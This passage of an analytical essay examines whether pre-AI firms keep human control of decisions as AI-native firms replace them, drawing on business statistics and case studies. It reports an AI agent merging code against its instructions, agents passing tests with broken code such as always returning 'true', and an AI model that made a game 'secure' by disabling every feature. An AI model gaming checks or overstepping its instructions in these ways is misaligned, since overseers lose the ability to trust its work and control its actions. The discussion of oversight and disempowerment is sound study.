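No firm in the first three rows existed ten years earlier, so after a decade of openings, closures and growth, new firms had only about 14 per cent of jobs. If the decade after ChatGPT's release is similar, pre-AI firms will still employ about 86 per cent of private-sector workers in late 2032. Replacement may have been unusually slow in the decade to 2019, because the number of new firms fell to about 326,000 in 2010, after the financial crisis.

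The next table shows the model's results using the official figures. The yearly loss in the last row is the rate at which old firms' share of jobs falls, after allowing for hiring by the firms that survive.

| What is counted | Yearly loss | Left after ten years, no conversion | If 5% convert each year | If 10% convert each year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Firms, at the average closure rate | 9.0% | 39% | 23% | 14% |
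| Firms, at the rate implied by their ages in 2011 | 6.5% | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Establishments over 15 years old | 4.5% | 63% | 38% | 22% |
| Jobs | 1.45% | 86% | 52% | 30% |

Conversion matters much more when we count jobs. If firms with 5 per cent of the old group's jobs converted each year, they would move more than three times as many jobs as replacement does. The conversion rates in the table are only examples, because survey figures on job cuts don't show how many firms have reorganized.

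If old firms' share of jobs fell by 1.45 per cent a year, it would take about 47 years to fall to half. In Hathaway and Litan's data, firms at least 16 years old had 72 per cent of private-sector jobs in 2011, which implies a somewhat faster loss of about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, the share would fall to half in 34 years. On these figures, pre-AI firms would employ most American workers until some time between 2056 and 2070.

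Firm size explains much of the difference between counting firms and counting jobs. Andersen and Rozsypal found that larger firms survive at higher rates and that very old firms are very large on average. In Sadeghi's figures, firms at least ten years old with fewer than 50 employees lost a net total of about 759,000 jobs in the year to March 2019, while larger firms of the same age gained about 736,000. New firms may therefore replace small old firms, such as dental practices and print shops, long before they replace large ones, such as banks.

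The share of jobs at older firms also varies by industry. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Dynamics Statistics Trace Evolution of Job Growth, Employment at U.S. Firms* (2022), firms more than five years old had about 90 per cent of all jobs in 2019, but nearly 95 per cent in the information sector. Their share was lower in restaurants and hotels than in other industries. Young firms therefore had an especially small share of jobs in a sector where AI can do a lot of the work.

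Despite their small role, new firms accounted for 90 per cent of net job growth in the same year, because a firm in its first year has no earlier jobs to lose and can only add to the total. Older firms hire and dismiss far more people, but their gains and losses nearly cancel out.

Job figures may understate how fast new firms are replacing old ones, for two reasons. First, the statistics date a firm from its oldest establishment, so if a forty-year-old insurer buys a two-year-old start-up, the start-up's staff then count as employees of a forty-year-old firm. Second, AI-native firms tend to have few employees, so their share of sales or of automated decisions could grow much faster than their share of jobs.

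Competition from AI could also make old firms close or shrink faster. But even if their yearly loss of jobs doubled to 2.9 per cent, they would still have about 75 per cent of jobs after ten years.

### Dividing up productivity growth

When an industry becomes more productive, economists similarly ask whether its firms improved or better firms took over. They divide the productivity growth into four parts: improvement within firms, shifts of workers between firms, the entry of new firms, and the exit of existing ones.

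Marlow Claims, the imaginary insurance office, competes with three others. Together, the four have 100 employees and settle an average of 12 claims per employee a day. Over five years, Marlow improves, a strong rival takes staff from a weak one, the worst office closes and a new one opens.

| Office | Staff, before and after | Claims per employee, before and after | Contribution to growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
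| Marlow | 30, 30 | 10, 12 | 0.6 (within) |
| Strong rival | 30, 40 | 20, 20 | 0.8 (between) |
| Weak rival | 20, 10 | 10, 10 | 0.2 (between) |
| Worst office | 20, closed | 5, closed | 1.4 (exit) |
| New office | none, 20 | none, 15 | 0.6 (entry) |
| Average or total | 100, 100 | 12, 15.6 | 3.6 |

Marlow's contribution is its share of staff times its improvement, or 0.3 × 2. For the other offices, the calculation multiplies the change in their share of staff by the gap between their productivity and the original average of 12. The worst office had a fifth of the staff and settled 7 fewer claims per employee than average, so closing it adds 0.2 × 7, or 1.4. (When a firm changes both its size and its productivity, economists need a further term, and they disagree about where to put it.)

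Only Marlow has changed how it works, and it accounts for a sixth of the growth. Someone who saw only the rise from 12 to 15.6 might easily think the whole industry had learned to work better. The example's general pattern is realistic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that less productive establishments are more likely to close, which makes room for new businesses and lets better existing ones expand.

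### French cotton mills

Closures of weak firms mattered a great deal in French cotton spinning after it mechanized. Women had spun yarn at home on simple wheels. The new machines usually ran on water power and needed closer supervision, so mill owners had to build factories and bring workers to them. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, compared a survey of 340 of these mills in 1806 with a census from around 1840. They made the same comparison for metalworks and paper mills, which had operated in plants for centuries and could fit new equipment into their existing arrangements.

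| Industry | Years between surveys | Growth in output per worker | Plants that survived | Implied closure rate per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cotton spinning | 34 | 127% | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| Metallurgy | 29 | 97% | 37.7% | 3.3% |
| Paper milling | 46 | 39% | 11.8% | 4.5% |

(The paper gives growth of 82, 68 and 33 per cent, but these are differences in logarithms, which the table converts into ordinary percentages.)

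The cotton industry became more productive mainly because its worst mills closed. Output per worker rose nearly fourfold at the tenth percentile, where nine mills in ten did better, but only about 40 per cent at the ninetieth. In the other two industries, both strong and weak plants became more productive. Many paper mills closed too, so a high closure rate alone doesn't explain the difference. The cotton mills that closed had been especially unproductive compared with those that survived.

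Juhász and colleagues think the early owners did not yet know how to organize a spinning factory. Cotton had to move continuously from one machine to the next, so a bad decision about the layout, the power supply or the management of workers could hold up the rest. Among 58 mills with known dates and dimensions, those built before 1820 had as many as seven floors and varied widely in shape. Later mills mostly had about three floors and were twice as long as they were wide. Owners of badly designed mills couldn't easily rebuild them, but newcomers could copy a design that worked. In 1806, mills of below-median age were about 58 per cent more productive than older ones, even though the median age was only three years. By 1840, younger mills no longer had an advantage.

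The survival figures probably overstate closures. The researchers matched mills by the owner's name or, where a commune had only one mill in the first survey, by location. In communes with more than one mill, a mill that changed hands could therefore count as closed. Among communes that started with a single cotton mill, 13 per cent still had one around 1840, compared with 24.6 per cent for paper mills and 52.5 per cent for metalworks. The cotton mills were also very young in 1806, and young businesses often fail in any industry. At the American closure rates given earlier, about 14 per cent of three-year-old establishments would be left after 34 years. Youth could therefore explain a good part of the low survival in cotton, though probably not all of it.

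The mills that closed had already adopted the new technology, and most of their founders had never run a home-spinning business. So the closest parallel today may be the first AI-native firms, which must organize around AI before anyone knows the best way to do it. Later AI-native firms may replace many of them while older companies survive. But changing software and instructions is much cheaper than moving the walls of a mill, so badly organized firms today have a better chance of correcting their mistakes than the mills did.

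### What AI has done to the number of new firms

Bena and colleagues' estimate of 20 per cent more start-up formation comes from a business directory covering 2020 to 2024. They measured each industry's exposure to generative AI by how often people used the chatbot Claude for the kinds of tasks that industry's workers do. They then compared how start-up formation changed in industries above and below the median exposure after generative AI became widely available. The 20 per cent is therefore a difference between those two groups, and does not mean that the whole country had 20 per cent more new firms.

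Using official data on tax-number applications, they estimate only 3.8 per cent, closer to Gupta and colleagues' 6 per cent. These data sort businesses into about 20 broad sectors that mix exposed and unexposed industries, which may hide part of the effect.

The exposure measure uses Claude conversations from December 2024, after the increase had begun. If founders of new software companies used Claude heavily, their industries would look exposed partly because so many people were starting firms there. This is less of a concern because two other exposure measures rank industries in broadly the same way, with correlations of 0.7 and 0.8.

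The new firms in exposed industries were also smaller, with about 25 per cent fewer employees. Bena and colleagues report that total employment in new firms rose by 7 per cent, although 20 per cent more firms, each 25 per cent smaller, would imply a 10 per cent fall (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90). The employment figure comes from official data on firms up to a year old and the number of firms comes from the directory, so the estimates cover different sets of firms and we can't simply multiply them.

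The rise in employment matters most for how fast new firms replace old ones. If it applied to every industry for ten years, new firms would end the decade with about 14.7 per cent of jobs instead of 13.7, and old firms with about 85 per cent instead of 86.

Bena and colleagues rated 44 per cent of the AI-native firms as highly dependent on other companies' models and another 51 per cent as partly dependent. A large price rise by one provider could therefore put many young firms in trouble at the same time.

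### Why an application is not yet an employer

More recent figures exist for business applications, which are requests for a federal tax number. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) reports that Americans filed 5.6 million in 2025 and that applications have risen 24 per cent since ChatGPT's release. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* that seasonally adjusted applications fell 6.0 per cent from September to October 2026, to 501,609.

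Many applicants for a business tax number never hire anyone. A freelance designer may want the number only to open a business bank account, and someone who plans a restaurant may fail to find premises. The U.S. Census Bureau counts a business as formed only when it first owes payroll tax (*Business Formation Statistics, June 2026*, 2026). The bureau expects 27,867 of October's applicants, about one in 18, to reach that point within four quarters.

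The proportion for September was similar, at 29,022 out of 534,947, or about 5.4 per cent, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026). Both are well below the 10.2 per cent average since 2005 reported by Finder, a personal-finance website. A 24 per cent rise in applications therefore doesn't imply an equal rise in new employers.

The number of expected employers is also a forecast, which the Census Bureau bases on what earlier applicants did. The forecast has a good record. Decker and Haltiwanger (2023) compared actual openings with applications from businesses likely to hire, and Decker (2024) describes the historical correlation between the two as tight. The pandemic surge in applications also led to hiring, and new establishments created about a million jobs a quarter from spring 2021 to autumn 2023. But if AI lets more founders run firms without employees, a forecast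 based on earlier founders will be too high.

Final counts of new firms will take time. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available* (2025) announced figures up to 2023, but these count new firms as of March, so they cover only about four months after ChatGPT appeared.

Even a complete count of employers would miss some of the change, because it would leave out businesses with no employees. The United States had 30.4 million of these in 2023, compared with 5.58 million firms with between 1 and 499 employees, according to Morris County EDC's *Census Bureau Data Tell the Small Business Story*. Most are tiny, but they can have large sales. PYMNTS describes Medvi, a company selling weight-loss treatment online, which Matthew Gallagher started from home in September 2024 with $20,000 and no employees. It had 250,000 customers and $401 million in sales in its first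 full year. As long as Medvi had only a handful of staff, a calculation weighted by jobs would count it for less than a busy restaurant.

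## Whether firms inherit human control from their founding

Firms founded before AI will probably employ most American workers for decades. If those firms keep people in control of their decisions and the firms that replace them do not, human control will slowly disappear from business as old firms close. This argument depends on five premises:

1. Firms settle early who controls their decisions.
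2. Pre-AI firms keep people in control out of conviction, and not merely because no machine could do the work.
3. The founders of AI-native firms leave human control out.
4. Human control is costly to add or remove later.
5. Competition, or the replacement of old firms by new ones, spreads the model without it.

The argument depends on all five. For example, if AI-native founders build human control into their firms, those firms could replace every older one without people losing control.

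### What *Gradual Disempowerment* claims about firms

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the broader worry behind this argument, that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and governments without any sudden AI takeover. All three now serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human work. As AI takes over the work, employers and governments have less reason to keep people content, and a threat to strike loses its force.

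Firms are a small but important part of this account, which includes a version of the premise about competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to face "a significant competitive disadvantage" against companies that give AI substantial control. They also expect investors to favour businesses that can grow without hiring.

The paper makes no claim about when firms were founded and has no data on individual firms. Its mechanism doesn't depend on imprinting, because the pressure to give up human control applies to every firm, and an old firm that yields to it ends up much like a new one. Imprinting would mainly affect how fast the change happens. If old firms keep human control until they close, the change has to wait until new firms replace them, but otherwise a forty-year-old insurer could give up control within a year.

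*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters less for firms, since AI can already do much of the work in question.

In the paper's account, soldiers and officials can limit what a government does by refusing orders. Claims clerks limit an insurer in a similar way. If the managers of Marlow Claims, the imaginary insurance office, told twenty clerks to reject every claim from one town, somebody would probably object or talk to a newspaper. Software might simply carry out the instruction. Marlow could therefore keep every formal approval it had in 1985 and still lose much of its human control when the clerks left.

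### How early firms settle who decides

SPEC is the best evidence that founders' ideas about control have lasting effects, since those ideas predicted how many managers a firm later had. But it applies to AI only by analogy, because it studied how founders controlled employees, not software, and excluded firms as small as some of the AI-native ones discussed below.

The harm SPEC found when firms changed employment models, which its researchers attributed to broken expectations, may not carry over either. An AI agent won't resign if it loses the power to approve payments, but the engineers who work with it might if they joined because they didn't have to wait for approval.

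An AI team at the software company StrongDM seems to have been imprinted very early. Three people formed the team in July 2025, and one of them, the company's co-founder and technology chief, describes its beginnings in McCarthy (2026), *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. In the first hour of its first day, the team wrote a charter whose most important line was "Hands off!", meaning that nobody would write code by hand. The idea came from a recent improvement in AI models, which had begun to get long programming tasks right instead of accumulating errors. By February 2026 the team's published rules also banned human code review.

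This case fits two parts of the definition of imprinting, a short formative period and a feature that reflects its time. It can't yet meet the third, that the feature outlasts the conditions that inspired it, because only seven months had passed and AI models had kept improving. McCarthy also describes the original idea as a hunch about writing code, so the ban on reviewing code may have come later, once the team had tests it trusted.

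Whelk, a one-person software firm, kept its rule on human control but changed how it enforced it. The founder explains in *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) that AI agents write most of the changes to the software, but none may merge a change, which means adding it to the official version. At first this rule was only a sentence in the agents' instructions. On 24 September 2026 an agent merged a change anyway. Four days later the founder set the server to refuse merge requests from agents, and no agent has merged a change since.

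Whelk's first code was then ten weeks old. In that time, the founder had gone from asking agents not to merge to making it impossible for them to do so. A SPEC-style interview about the founder's intentions would have shown no change.

### Whether older firms keep people in charge out of conviction

Until a few years ago, people checked most of a firm's work because nothing else could, so we can infer little from this about whether the firm valued human control. A better test is what the firm does once a machine can do the checking.

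Founding dates are a poor guide on this test. Sequoia Capital, an investor in StrongDM, dates the company's founding to 2015. According to Zero Shot Press' *The Software Factory* (2026), McCarthy had spent two decades building software in the ordinary way and had once expanded an engineering team from two founders to more than seventy people. So an unusually strict rule against human review came from an experienced manager at a pre-AI firm.

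Replit, which makes tools for building software with AI, also predates ChatGPT. Its chief executive claims in *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company* (Masad, 2026) that it has reorganized around agents. In his account, people set the goals and remain accountable, while agents must ask for approval to go beyond clear limits. He reports that engineers nearly tripled their output of code in the first half of 2026, while product incidents stayed flat. Replit sells this way of working to other companies, so it has a reason to describe the results favourably. Still, it is an older firm that at least intends to keep human control as it reorganizes around agents.

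Many firms seem to have made no decision. Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), based on two years of data from 22,000 developers, describes AI going from assistant to author "without a deliberate decision by most organizations". Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* highlights the report's finding that changes merged with no review rose by 31.3 per cent. AI produced more code than reviewers could read, and the median review took more than five times as long, so some code went in unread.

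Teams with disciplined engineering practices did no better than the rest. This counts against the premise, because we would most expect careful review to survive in those teams. But the rise in unread changes may be smaller than it sounds. If the figure measures the share of changes that go unread, then a share of 10% before would be about 13% now. If it counts unread changes, the share may even have fallen, since developers also merged many more changes.

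Developers still believe in review, but that belief isn't enough to preserve human control. Hyrax reports a 2026 survey by the software company Sonar in which 96 per cent of developers did not fully trust AI's code, yet only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project.

Even a company with decades of rules for checking people's work may have to invent new ones for AI. Amazon held an internal meeting about a series of outages linked partly to AI-assisted changes, according to Qodo, a company that sells code-review tools. A senior Amazon executive acknowledged that safeguards for AI coding tools were "not yet fully established".

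### Who checks AI's work in new firms

The clearest evidence on AI-native firms comes from founders who have published their rules. Four small teams show how much these rules differ.

| Firm or team | People | Does a person approve each change? | Main protection against a bad change |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Whelk | 1 | Yes | The founder reads it after AI reviewers have |
| Vycari | 2 | Yes | A founder decides after tests and automated review |
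| StrongDM's AI team | 3 | No | Simulated users try out the software |
| Spawn | Not given | No | Monitoring, and reversal within 30 seconds |

Whelk's founder has kept other powers besides merging. An agent can suggest new work but can't decide to start it, and only the founder can mark a finished task as done. An agent that needs a decision must put a specific question to the founder and may not write the answer itself. Agents also may not propose ways for the founder to check less.

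Vycari's founders hand more of the routine work to agents. In Hutchison (2026), *The Agent That Never Merges*, one of them describes waking up to find that an agent has read the list of known problems, chosen one that is ready, written a fix and responded to an automated reviewer's comments. A founder then decides whether the fix is good enough to ship. Most of the problems on the list also came from agents. For larger planned features, a person works with an agent from beginning to end.

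StrongDM's team tested code instead of reading it. Ordinary tests were unreliable because the agents passed them with code that didn't work, for example code that always returned "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios describing what a user would want to do, and often kept them outside the codebase so that agents couldn't rewrite them to fit the code. Simulated users run through the scenarios on copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs. The score is the share of runs that would probably satisfy a real user.

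A person could still refuse to release software with that score, so a ban on reading code doesn't remove all human control. On its website, *Factory*, StrongDM's team reserves human effort for specifying what the software should do and correcting the system as a whole. The team gives up the chance that a reader will notice a fault nobody thought to test for. This is a serious loss because the software manages who can use which services. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, calls security software the last thing one would expect people to build from unreviewed AI code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) goes further and argues that the team's rules invert how we assign responsibility for software and that regulators are not prepared for this.

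Spawn, an online game whose players can change the game world by describing what they want, has gone furthest in giving control to agents. Willison (2026) summarizes an account by Jacob Sansbury, who is building it with a swarm of agents. The agents alter the live game directly and release changes every hour. When something breaks, an agent takes charge of the incident. During one attempt to fix security problems, a different AI model made the game secure by turning off every feature. Willison thinks the approach works surprisingly well for a game but has trouble imagining it where mistakes are more serious.

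These cases show that not all AI-native founders leave out human control, but they don't show how many do. People write about rules that are unusual or that they are proud of, so the typical start-up may resemble none of the four. Surveys mostly compare teams by size. LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026) found that small teams rely heavily on AI to write code, while larger organizations are more cautious. Osmani (2026) observes that developers working alone rely on automated tests, while teams want human reviewers for shared understanding and compliance. Most new firms are small, so differences that seem to come from a firm's founding era may partly come from its size.

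Founders also learn from the companies that supply their AI, and not all of that teaching favours full autonomy. An Anthropic course on AI-native software development describes agents that diagnose problems and start work by themselves but can act only through controlled routes, with people still triaging and reviewing the work.

### A small firm with control and a large one without it

AI-native firms have fewer employees and managers than other start-ups, but headcount is a poor guide to whether anyone can stop their software. Suppose two former Marlow managers now run a five-person start-up whose software settles 6,000 claims a day. The software holds every claim above $5,000 until a founder has read it. One employee reads a random 60 of the other claims each day. Someone who can freeze all payments is always on call, and the team tests the freeze every month. One founder answers to the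 insurers for mistakes.

A daily sample of 60 is enough to catch a common fault. If the software gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is:

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

Over two days it rises to about 91 per cent. But sampling will usually miss a rare mistake, so the founders read each expensive claim.

Now suppose a national insurer with 10,000 employees uses software to settle 60,000 claims a day. One department owns the software, another the data and a third the payments. On Monday the complaints staff notice that the software is rejecting valid claims for storm damage, but they can only apologize and report it. The committee that can suspend the software meets on Thursday, after the software has settled another 180,000 claims. If the start-up's employee noticed the same fault and took an hour to freeze payments, the start-up's software would settle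 another 250 claims in that time.

The insurer has far more people and probably far more rules, but no one who both sees the problem and has the authority to act on it.

### Adding control after the founding

Whelk's founder took four days to turn a written rule into an enforced one. The change was easy partly because the founder had nobody to persuade, and partly because this control had been intended from the firm's beginning. A company that never planned for it would have more work to do.

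Butler, who writes about working with agents, warns that adding governance later is expensive because people have to reconstruct from logs and memory what an agent was supposed to do and on whose authority. The start-up above could install a payment freeze this week even if it had never had one. But if it hadn't recorded why its software rejected a claim last year, no later reform would recover the reason.

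Human control is also harder to add when a firm has built other practices that depend on working without it. Spawn treats an hour without a release as its most severe kind of incident. Its agents lose track of older work, and frequent releases help them stay coherent. If a person had to approve every hourly release, someone would have to be at work all 168 hours of the week, which would take 4.2 full-time employees at 40 hours each, before holidays. Spawn reportedly spends over $3 million a month on AI, about 30 times its payroll, which puts the payroll at roughly $100,000 a month. Five reviewers would probably be a large addition to the staff, and waiting for their approval would slow the releases that help keep the agents coherent.

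AT&T had a similar problem with its switchboards, where changing one task made little sense unless the company changed the others too. The pattern is path dependence as much as imprinting, but the practical result is similar.

If imprinting is strong enough to preserve human control in old firms, it should also preserve the lack of human control in new ones. An AI-native firm that began without approvals might struggle to add them even after an accident had convinced its founders that they were necessary. Some of its engineers would leave, because they had joined a company that promised not to slow them down. Such a change is possible, since SPEC's engineering firms often moved to formal rules as they grew, but the firms that moved to bureaucracy also tended to lose more employees.

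If imprinting is weak, AI-native firms can add human control whenever they need it, but pre-AI firms can also drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Someone who trusts old firms to keep their habits can't consistently expect new firms to correct theirs easily.

Adding human control may be harder than losing it. A firm that adds an approval step has to decide who approves, give that person time and make everyone else wait. No one has to decide anything for code to go unread, as some did in Faros AI's data. Human control could therefore weaken in both groups of firms, whatever their founders believed.

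### What the law and customers require

Founders don't have complete freedom in this. The most direct legal requirement comes from the European Union's AI Act, which puts special duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to override its output or stop it, which is very close to human control as defined here.

Those duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on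 ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the postponed duties, which bind companies that use high-risk systems as well as those that provide them.

The duties depend on what a system does, so a four-person start-up that uses AI to screen job applicants in Europe is subject to them, while a large old publisher that uses AI to write advertisements generally is not. Much of what this section has described also falls outside them, since letting an agent merge ordinary code, for example, is not in itself a high-risk use.

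The delay matters more if imprinting is strong. Founders have sixteen more months to set up firms without an enforceable duty of oversight, and those firms may later have to add controls to products designed without them. However, a founder who plans to sell recruitment software in 2028 already knows the rule is coming and has good reason to prepare for it.

Business customers can apply pressure sooner than legislators. Before buying software, a bank will often ask for an independent audit of the supplier's controls, including how the supplier approves changes. A start-up that makes changes without human approval then has to convince the auditor that its automated checks are good enough, or lose the sale. Lovable's promises about security and permissions suggest that a young company can face this pressure soon after it starts seeking large customers.

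Some suppliers are already betting that companies will pay for proof of human control. One of them, the security company Delinea, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026, according to *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026). Two weeks later, Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea that uses StrongDM's technology and is meant to prove that a verified human authorized an AI agent's actions. StrongDM had thus become part of a business selling human authorization a month after publishing a rule against human review of code. A company can consistently do both, because it can stop reading code and still require a person to approve dangerous actions. The product announcement doesn't show how many customers want this kind of proof.

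Insurers could add to the pressure by charging more, or refusing cover, when nobody can halt a firm's software, though it is unclear how often they do. Directors also face some pressure. Since the Caremark case of 1996, courts in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, have accepted that directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the company. Such claims rarely succeed, and a board can meet this standard by receiving regular reports, even if nobody has the power to stop a system. Directors' liability therefore does less to encourage human control than customers do when they refuse to buy.

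### Would competition remove human control?

Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that human oversight slows firms down. At Whelk, the founder is deliberately the bottleneck, so the firm can release only as much as one person can read carefully in a day. As output grows, review takes more people. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and a peak of 30,401 on one day in September, according to Willison. If a reviewer can read 20 changes a day, reviewing that peak day's changes in a day would take about 1,500 people.

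But working without review has drawbacks too. StrongDM's team suggested spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month. In Faros AI's data, incidents per change more than tripled as firms adopted AI, though the data cover both reviewed and unreviewed changes.

Whether a firm gains by keeping a human reviewer depends on a simple comparison. Review pays for itself when:

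p × L > r

Here p is the chance that the reviewer catches a serious mistake that every automated check missed, L is what the mistake would cost the firm, and r is the cost of the review. Suppose p is one in 1,000 and a review costs $20. In a game that can undo a bad change in 30 seconds, a mistake might cost $500, so review saves 50 cents on average and isn't worth it. In payment software, a mistake might cost $100,000, so review saves $100 on average, and a competitor that skips it will lose money.

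Competition should therefore remove human review from some work and preserve it in other work. But it removes too much review when someone other than the firm pays for mistakes. If customers bear $90,000 of the $100,000 loss, review saves the firm only $10 and costs $20. The firm does better by skipping the review, even though it and its customers together lose $80 each time. Laws, audits and insurance can correct this by making the firm bear more of the loss, or by requiring review whatever it costs. Kulveit and colleagues expect mandatory oversight to serve mostly as a stopgap, because the more a rule costs firms, the more reason they have to evade it.

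The comparison also depends on whether the reviewer properly reads the code. Kabuika argues in *Let the Agent Merge* that human approval has become a ritual, in which people approve code they haven't properly read. Where this is true, p is close to zero and a firm loses little protection by dropping the step. Kabuika would have people exercise judgement earlier, by defining the product and deciding what proof an agent must supply before it can merge its own work. Members of Anthropic's Claude Code team, quoted by Willison, similarly think firms should ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, human or automated, would catch it. Under either approach, a firm could reduce human review and still keep human control, provided that somebody can halt the agents and is responsible for the standard of proof.

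Better AI will probably lower p for routine work, as automated checks catch more of the mistakes a human reviewer would have caught. It may lower p less for decisions where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, such as whether an insurer should reject a doubtful claim from a customer in difficulty.

If competition does spread a model without human control, existing firms will probably adopt it long before new ones replace them. Masad predicts that every Fortune 500 company will be "self-driving" by the end of 2030. His forecast is also a sales pitch, and it still has people setting limits and approving some actions. But a company that has given AI agents the work, the records and most of the decisions could later remove those approvals by changing a setting, without closing or hiring anyone new.
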